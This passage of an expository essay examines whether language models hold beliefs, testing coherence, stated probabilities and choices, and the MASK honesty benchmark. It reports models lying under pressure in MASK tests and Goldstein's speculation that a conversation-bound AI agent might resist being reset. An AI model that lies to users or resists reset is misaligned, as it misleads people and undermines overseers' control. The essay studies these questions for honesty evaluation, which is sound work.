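All these methods reward consistency, but consistent answers can be false. Logical relations between questions reduce the number of coherent sets of answers, but they rule out all the false ones only if logic alone determines every answer.

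Like Contrast-Consistent Search, the search for labels could get every label backwards. If it labelled the worse reply as the better one in every pair, no label would break the rule against preferring both replies, and a model that saw the other labels could work out the pattern and predict each one. Wen and colleagues' search still found the right direction on its main tasks, presumably because the model started with a strong enough preference for the usual meaning of "better". Following the rule doesn't guarantee accuracy. When the study's human volunteers guessed which of two blog posts a man had written, their answers never broke the corresponding rule, but only 60% were right. The model's labels led to 80% accuracy.

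Overconfidence can also make a model look more coherent than it is. Before any training, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had a median Dutch-book profit close to zero on Dragonevskiy's main test. It was also nearly certain about almost everything, even though some questions were about invented things, for which 0.5 would have been the appropriate answer. Dragonevskiy concludes that this overconfidence explains part of the model's apparent coherence.

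Each method therefore needs other information to choose among the coherent sets. The search relies on what the model learned in pretraining, and Dragonevskiy's training relies on statements known to be true. LawZero's Predictor would rely on its prior and its data, and could still be wrong if either was poor. Coherence doesn't rule out false beliefs, since a bettor who uses only logic can't win money from what Dragonevskiy calls a "coherent flat-earther".

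### Before and after training

Suppose a system gives rain a probability of 0.70 and dry weather 0.50, and after training it gives 0.60 and 0.40. The new answers are coherent, but so are 0.70 and 0.30, 0.50 and 0.50, and 0.99 and 0.01. The penalty for incoherence is zero for all of these pairs, so which one the system gives depends on the rest of the training.

Dragonevskiy's four runs without the anchor show how large this effect can be. They used the same starting model and method and differed only in their random seeds, but some ended with informative probabilities and others with useless ones. If training had simply uncovered the original model's opinions, the runs should have agreed.

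A trained system's answers are good evidence of what it computes now, but weaker evidence about the original system, because training changed the weights that produce them. The original system may have had the same beliefs and expressed them badly, or it may have had no single set of beliefs until training created one. This difference doesn't matter to someone who only needs a consistent forecaster and can test the new system for accuracy, but finding out what the original system believed requires keeping a copy of it to study. The search for labels can help because it doesn't change the weights until the final fine-tuning, though the labels it finds still depend on the rules and examples that the researchers supply.

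## Deciding whether the recovered distribution is what the system believes

People disagree about what it would take for a language model to believe anything, so studying the original system doesn't settle what it believed. This disagreement matters for judging whether a model is lying, since a lie is a statement the speaker believes to be false.

### What would make it a belief

Representationalism, one tradition in philosophy, holds that a belief is an internal state that represents the world as being a certain way and plays the right part in producing behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models at least have the representations. One of their main examples is a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without the board or the rules. Probes could read from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty,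 with an error rate of 1.7%. The model also did equally well on games that began with an opening move missing from its training data.

It is harder to show that such representations function as beliefs. One version of this condition is Herrmann and Levinstein's requirement that the model use the representation. Many philosophers would add that beliefs have to guide action together with desires. For example, someone who thinks rain is 30% likely takes an umbrella only if they mind getting wet.

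Interpretationists instead hold that a system has beliefs and desires if these explain its behaviour well enough, whatever is going on inside it. The computer scientist Bryan Wilder, who holds a view of this kind, describes two extremes. A system has no beliefs if an observer can learn nothing from its response in one situation about its response in another, while a perfect Bayesian who always maximises expected utility clearly has them. The observer's predictions have to come from supposing that the system acts sensibly on its information and goals. Predictability alone isn't enough, because a falling stone is predictable too, and without this restriction an observer could explain any behaviour by making up strange enough beliefs and desires.

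Goldstein and Levinstein think the evidence is mixed. Coding agents break a task into steps, write and test programs, and change their plans when something fails, which is easy to describe in terms of beliefs and goals. But users set the goals, and each session usually starts from nothing. They consider instability the most serious problem, because a small change in the wording of a question can greatly change what a model does.

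Some sceptics deny that language models represent the world. They argue that a model trained on text has no contact with the things the text is about, or only repeats patterns. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing the world may be the best way to predict text about it, and that the Othello results are hard to explain as memorisation.

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, raise a different doubt. They grant that models have representations, but point out that not every representation is a belief. Someone who imagines being head chef at a French restaurant makes no mistake if they aren't, but someone who believes it does, because beliefs are supposed to be true. The internal states of a model trained only to predict text are supposed to help with prediction, so a false representation that helps is not a mistake. Hofweber and colleagues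 conclude that such a model probably has no beliefs, but that further training for truthfulness could give it some.

Their argument also applies to coherence. Text on the internet contradicts itself, so a model of that text has no particular reason to be coherent. A model that aims at the truth does have a reason, because the world contains no contradictions. In their view, an incoherent chatbot may therefore be irrational, while an incoherent text predictor is more like a toaster, to which standards of rationality don't apply.

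Hofweber and colleagues would measure how strongly a model believes something by the token probability of "yes", extended to cover every way of agreeing or disagreeing. This measure can make mild doubt look like near certainty, as with the forecaster who always said "no" to rain.

### Goldstein's argument

The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that a system that predicts the next word can't avoid giving incoherent probabilities. He makes three assumptions:

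1. The model's token probabilities respect meaning. It gives "yes" the same probability after "Is A true?" as it gives "no" after "Is A not true?", and its answers about A, B and "A or B" fit together in the same way.
2. The model is uncertain about claims of likelihood, so it spreads its probability over several possible answers to "How likely is A?".
3. The program picks the reply by taking the likeliest one or by drawing at random according to the token probabilities.

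His example works for a football match. Suppose the model's replies reflect three hypotheses about the chances, each of them coherent:

| | Weight in the model | Home win | Draw | Home win or draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Hypothesis 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Hypothesis 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

When someone asks for the probability of a home win, "30%" has a token probability of 0.4 and the other two replies have 0.3 each, so a program that always picks the most likely reply writes "30%". For a draw, it writes "40%". Hypotheses 2 and 3 give the same reply for "home win or draw", so "30%" has a token probability of 0.6 and the program writes it instead of "70%". No joint distribution fits these three replies, because the probability of "home win or draw" would have to be 30% + 40% = 70%.

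If the model bets at these prices on tickets that pay $100, it buys a home-win ticket for $30 and a draw ticket for $40, and sells a "home win or draw" ticket for $30. The payouts cancel whatever the result, so the model loses $40. Drawing replies at random is no safer, because the model may follow one hypothesis in one session and another in the next.

The same mechanism can produce circular preferences. Suppose a model gives a weight of 0.4 to the ranking A, B, C and 0.2 each to B, C, A, to C, A, B and to C, B, A. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with a total weight of 0.6. A model that starts with B and always gives the most likely reply would pay a little to swap B for A, then A for C, then C for B, and would end up with B again and less money.

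A person unsure about the same three hypotheses would average them and get 21%, 25% and 46%, which are coherent. Goldstein thinks the problem is that choosing the most likely description of an answer is a different task from working out the best answer.

Goldstein thinks this also counts against the idea that models have beliefs. People's choices are often inconsistent too, but psychologists can usually describe them as sensible choices plus some noise or a few known biases. He thinks a language model's output is better explained as following the token probabilities. He argues similarly against locating beliefs in a model's activations. A belief there would have to affect the output by combining with something like a desire, but the program picks tokens by their probability, not their value. He allows that a network could in principle contain beliefs and desires that manipulate its token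 probabilities, but says its output would still be incoherent.

### A model that settles on one number

Suppose a model calculates the weighted averages before it replies, in its reasoning text or its activations. It then writes "21%" for a home win, "25%" for a draw and "46%" for either, each with a token probability close to 1. The model still predicts tokens, and the program still draws its replies at random. Its token probabilities are consistent with what the replies mean, because all three percentages come from the same distribution. Only the second assumption fails, and the replies are coherent.

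Goldstein accepts that such a model may be conceptually possible but argues that training discourages it. Texts disagree about how likely things are, so a model that predicts them accurately has to spread its probability over several answers. Part of the training also penalises extreme predictions.

But a good text predictor spreads its probability across several tokens only when the text so far leaves the next one open. It should give nearly all its probability to "408" after "17 × 24 =", and to "21%" after a page of reasoning that ends in a calculation of 21%. Companies also train chatbots further by rewarding good answers, and this training may not preserve the variety of opinions in the original text. Goldstein sets it aside because the program still picks tokens by their probabilities. It does, but his defence of the second assumption relies on the model imitating varied text. Little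 variation may remain in practice, as with GPT-OSS-120B, which nearly always repeated its answers about share returns.

A model that spreads its probability over several hypotheses may still make coherent choices. If one hypothesis has a weight above 0.5, its answer is always the most likely, so a program that picks the most likely answer will always follow that hypothesis. Likewise, if one ranking of A, B and C has a weight above 0.5, the program's choices will all follow that ranking.

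Under Goldstein's own assumptions, random replies are less of a problem than he suggests. Over many sessions, the replies about a home win average 0.4 × 30% + 0.3 × 10% + 0.3 × 20% = 21%. Those about a draw average 25%, and those about "home win or draw" average 46%. These are the same numbers the sensible person would give. A tester who repeats each question and averages the answers therefore recovers a coherent set, even though individual replies conflict.

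Zhu and Griffiths found that sums of GPT-4's probabilities that should equal zero deviated from it in a consistent direction. Random choice among coherent hypotheses would not produce a consistent deviation, so it is more likely that the token probabilities failed Goldstein's first assumption. Goldstein has shown that predicting tokens doesn't guarantee coherence, so we still have to measure whether a given model is coherent.

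### The model, the conversation or the character

Goldstein accepts that his argument applies only to questions asked in separate sessions, because within one conversation the model can read its earlier replies. After writing 30% for a home win and 40% for a draw, a capable model can assign nearly all its probability to "70%" when asked for the chance of a home win or a draw. Goldstein therefore distinguishes the *agent of the model*, which would have to be consistent across all its sessions, from the *agent of the context*, which exists only for one conversation.

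Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a chatbot whose behavior is unstable may be more than one agent. If it writes poetry on Monday and plays chess on Tuesday, there may be two agents, one of which wants to win at chess and has no interest in poetry. Alternatively, they say, the model may have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say different things to different people in pursuit of it. In that case, changing answers would be evidence of lying rather than of a lack of beliefs.

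It isn't obvious that consistency within a conversation amounts to having beliefs. Goldstein compares it to "resolute choice", in which a person makes choices that fit their earlier ones even when they would now prefer something else. Such a person may have adopted a coherent view at the start, or may have incoherent views that earlier decisions override, and the conversation looks the same either way. When the order of the questions changes the probabilities, as it could with Gemini's answers about the 2028 election, the first reply has at least partly created the view that the later replies fit.

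The three hypotheses in the football example could also be three agents, each with its own coherent distribution. The program would then pick an agent at random for each session, and averaging the replies would pool the agents' opinions. The average would still be a useful forecast, but it might not match what any agent believes. In this example, the pooled probability of a home win is 21%, and no agent gives that answer.

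A third candidate is a character that can appear in many conversations. If instructions make a model answer as a cautious doctor in one session and a reckless gambler in another, the two characters' probabilities may differ for the same reason two people's do. Wilder asks whether the model is better thought of as a platform that simulates several agents or as one agent whose beliefs underlie all the characters. Conflicts between the characters would count against the coherence of a single underlying agent, but not against that of the separate simulated agents.

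Whether the beliefs are attributed to the model or to a particular conversation determines which answers can be combined into one distribution. A tester who wants the model's distribution should collect answers in fresh sessions with the same instructions. One who wants a conversation's distribution can copy the conversation at a fixed point and ask one question in each copy.

Goldstein thinks the difference also matters for safety. If the system is coherent only within each conversation, an agent that formed in a long conversation could expect the agent in the next one to have different goals, and might resist being reset. He also suggests that people might drain a hostile AI's resources by offering it bets that it is sure to lose, which would work only if the AI couldn't keep track of its earlier choices.

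### Whether choices follow the stated probability

Interpretationism can be tested, because it requires a system's choices to fit the beliefs an observer ascribes to it. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) developed two tests of whether a stated probability could be the belief behind a model's choices in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They asked the model for the probability in one session and for the choice in another, using cases with known outcomes.

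The first test checks whether the stated probability contains everything the model knows that affects its choice. If it does, then once an observer knows the stated probability, learning the choice should not help them predict the outcome, or vice versa.

Suppose a model states a 30% probability of a disease for each of 100 patients. In separate sessions, it diagnoses the disease in 50 of them and rules it out in the other 50. If 30% of each group turn out to be ill, the diagnoses add no information to the stated probability. If 40% of the first group and 20% of the second are ill, the model has used information in its diagnoses that it left out of the stated probability. Such models must, in the words of Yamin and colleagues, "know more than they say".

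The second test checks whether, as the stated probability of a disease rises, the model shifts towards actions that are better if the patient has it. The shift can be gradual and partly random, and the tester doesn't need to know how much weight the model gives to each kind of mistake. This matters because a cautious doctor and a bold one can make different choices with the same belief.

Both tests are needed, because a system that states random numbers and makes random choices passes the first, since its choices contain no information about the outcome. Yamin and colleagues prove that if a system passes both, its behaviour on those cases is indistinguishable from that of some roughly rational agent who believes the stated probabilities. They describe this result as a failure to refute the stated belief, not proof of it, since a skilled deceiver could also pass.

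They applied the tests to four medical problems: structural heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and of crying in children. For each problem, they used 200 cases with five repetitions. The models were GPT-5 with high and minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and the smaller Llama 4 Scout. Each model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide.

All 16 combinations of model and problem failed the first test in its strict form. To see how much this mattered, the researchers measured how far knowing the choice reduced the squared error of a prediction that already used the stated probability:

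| | Average reduction in error |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% |

In the example with 100 patients, replacing a flat "30%" with the true figures of 20% and 40% lowers the error from 0.21 to 0.20, or by 4.8%, so GPT-5's stated probabilities left out about as much as the flat "30%" does. The averages cover problems with very different results. Across the four models, the error fell by 16% for heart disease and 2% for fever.

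The models did better on the second test. In nine of the 16 combinations, the choices clearly moved in the right direction as the stated probability rose. Six more were consistent with this but less clear, and only Llama's choices about fever clearly broke the rule.

A model can fail the first test without withholding what it believes, because stated probabilities are often coarse and vary between sessions. If a model's underlying probability for a patient is 0.40 but it writes "30%" in one session, its choice in another session may still reflect the 0.40. The choice would then add information because the stated number was a poor measurement.

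### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treat every answer, including the stated probability, as a noisy sign of one hidden number. They test whether that number is enough to predict how the model will answer other prompts about the same case.

They used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model decided whether to test a patient for chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read a transcript of Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify which of them is secretly the werewolf, and judged whether a given player was the werewolf. In the third, it predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result.

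For each case, the model answered 16 prompts in separate sessions. One asked for a probability, two asked for a rating on a five-point scale, and one asked for a plain decision, such as whether to test the patient. The other twelve presented four decision problems in three ways. Here is one of the problems:

- *Threshold*: act if the probability of the event is above 20%.
- *Costs*: missing the event is four times as bad as a false alarm.
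- *Bet*: gain four points if the event happens and lose one if it doesn't.

These call for the same decision from anyone who cares only about the average result. At a probability of 0.25, a bet that wins four points or loses one has an expected gain of 0.25 × 4 − 0.75 × 1 = 0.25 points, so the model should accept it. If the bet won two points instead, which corresponds to a threshold of 33%, the model would lose 0.25 points on average and should refuse.

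The researchers fitted a simple statistical model in which the chance of acting can only rise with the hidden number. Without this restriction, a single real number with enough digits could encode any set of 16 answers. They estimated the hidden number for each new case from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest.

They measured success mainly by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ordering scores 1. The most capable models scored between about 0.8 and 0.95, and weaker ones scored much lower. Using two hidden numbers instead of one, or a more flexible link between the number and the answers, made no detectable difference.

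For the best models, the predictions also remained accurate when the researchers fitted the statistical model to two ways of presenting a decision and tested it on the third, or fitted it in two domains and tested it in the third.

This weakens Goldstein's claim that token probabilities explain a model's output better than beliefs do. Token probabilities determine each reply, but an observer has to run the model on every new prompt to find them. The observer can instead infer one number from a few answers and use it to predict many others without running the model again. Interpretationists look for this kind of usefulness in a belief.

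A stated probability was a good measurement of the hidden number. For the best models, it alone gave over 90% of the improvement over guessing that all the other answers gave together. It was considerably less accurate for weaker models. Weaker models also acted at different probability thresholds depending on how a decision was presented, and often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the same decision in another form. A cautious person might do this too, so it isn't necessarily a mistake. The effect was largely absent in the strongest models, such as GPT-5.6 Terra.

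In a further experiment, Smolin and Wilder looked at how much the hidden number depends on the model and how much on the particular run. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about a case several times without committing to a probability, then copied each piece of reasoning and asked for a probability in each copy. About half of the variation in the answers about a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Answers from one piece of reasoning still helped predict answers from another, but usually less well than they predicted other answers from the same piece.

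Some of the belief forms during the reasoning. A stated probability of 70% may describe the model after one line of thought, when others would have led it to 50%. An average over many separate runs summarizes the model better than a single stated probability does. Averaging over copies of one run gives a better summary of that run only.

### One event or many events

These results are compatible with the many conflicts between models' probabilities, because they come from a different kind of test. Smolin and Wilder measured the same event in many ways, whereas tests of coherence measure several related events, usually in one way, and check whether the probabilities are consistent with each other. A model can pass either kind of test and fail the other.

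Suppose a model has a sensible probability for every event but squares it before using it for anything. For a patient with a 0.60 probability of kidney disease, it uses 0.36. It states "36%", recommends a test when the threshold is 33%, and refuses a bet that needs a probability above 40%. All of its answers about the patient having the disease fit one hidden number. Its answers about the patient not having the disease also fit one number, 0.40² = 0.16. But the two numbers add up to 0.52 instead of 1, so a bettor could make a Dutch book against the model.

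Concordance wouldn't reveal the squaring, because it depends only on the order of the cases, which squaring doesn't change. Comparing bets and thresholds wouldn't reveal it either, because the model uses the squared number in both.

Besides testing models' choices, Yamin and colleagues tested whether each model's probabilities were consistent with each other. They compared a model's direct probability of a diagnosis with the total calculated from its probabilities for different kinds of patient. The law of total probability requires these to be equal, but the gap was usually much larger for the models than for a statistical program trained on the true probabilities, and no model was consistently the best. Models that did well on the tests of choices didn't necessarily do well on this one. The researchers had expected this, since someone can sincerely hold beliefs that break the laws of probability.

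People often give incoherent probabilities, as the participants did in Imannezhad and colleagues' study of the 2020 election. If incoherence ruled out beliefs, most voters would have had none about the election. Goldstein also grants that some incoherence is compatible with having beliefs and desires.

The results so far are therefore better evidence that capable models have something like a belief about each event than that they have a belief state, a single joint distribution over related events. Testing for a belief state would require combining the two methods. For the football match in the earlier protocol, a tester could ask for decisions and bets as well as a probability for each of the nine events, estimate a hidden number for each event, and then measure how far the nine numbers are from any joint distribution. If the numbers were nearly coherent and predicted the model's choices,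 an interpretationist could reasonably call the distribution the model's belief state.

A representationalist would want more than behavioural evidence, because different mechanisms can produce similar behaviour. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their findings and still deny that the models believe anything.

### When a false statement is a lie

The disagreement matters for tests of honesty. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that contradicts the speaker's beliefs and that the speaker intends someone to accept as true. A model that wrongly believes the US poverty rate in 2020 was below 5%, and says so, is inaccurate but honest. A tester therefore has to find out what a model believes before calling its statement a lie.

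The benchmark contains 1,500 examples, each built around a fact. A "pressure prompt" gives the model a reason to state something false, for example in publicity for an organisation. In separate conversations, the researchers ask about the fact three times without pressure. For yes-or-no facts, they add two questions about related details. If the answers agree, the researchers treat them as the model's belief and count a statement under pressure as a lie if it contradicts them. If the answers disagree, the researchers record no belief and don't count the statement as a lie.

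Among ten leading models from early 2025, the share of examples in which the model lied ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Larger models got more of the facts right but weren't more honest. They also gave consistent answers more often, which Ren and colleagues take as support for treating their beliefs as real.

The rule about missing beliefs can distort comparisons. A model that answered every neutral question inconsistently would have no beliefs to contradict, so it would get a perfect honesty score. If a new version were more consistent but otherwise behaved the same, its score could only stay the same or fall. In one of their analyses, Ren and colleagues left out the cases without a consistent belief, which avoids this problem.

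The benchmark also treats belief as all or nothing. A model that gives a claim a probability of 55% might answer "yes" to all three neutral questions, because that is the better guess. If it then said "no" under pressure, the benchmark would count that as a lie, just as it would for a model that was 99% sure. Eliciting a probability as well would distinguish the two models.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, doubt that a model is always lying when it contradicts the answer it gave to a neutral prompt. In one MASK example, the model plays a secret service agent who must tell the president whether documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that they were, but its reply included stage directions such as "I snap to attention". It seemed to be writing fiction, and an actor who speaks false lines in a play isn't lying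 to the audience. When Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether prompts like these would occur in real use, most rated them much less plausible than genuine prompts.

A prompt may also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. But with the MASK prompts, telling Gemini to stop role-playing almost always got it to give its real identity. If Gemini had come to believe that it was Qwen, "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake, even though it contradicted what Gemini says in other conversations.

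MASK compares statements from different conversations, so it assumes that a belief belongs to the model and stays the same when the prompt changes. If beliefs instead belong to a conversation or a character, the tester needs to know what the model believed in the conversation where it made the false statement. Asking the model in that conversation may not work, because a model that is lying can lie again. A probe might help, but Lampinen and colleagues found that probe readings can reverse during a conversation, so the tester would have to show that the probe still works in the conversation being tested. Reasoning text can show that the model is lying if it states an intention to deceive someone, but a model might deceive without writing this down.

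Ren and colleagues removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether its earlier statement had been true. Its answers matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of the cases labelled as honest or as lies. This supports the claim that GPT-4o could recognise its false statements as false. But a model that had only been playing a character would give the same answers once it stopped.
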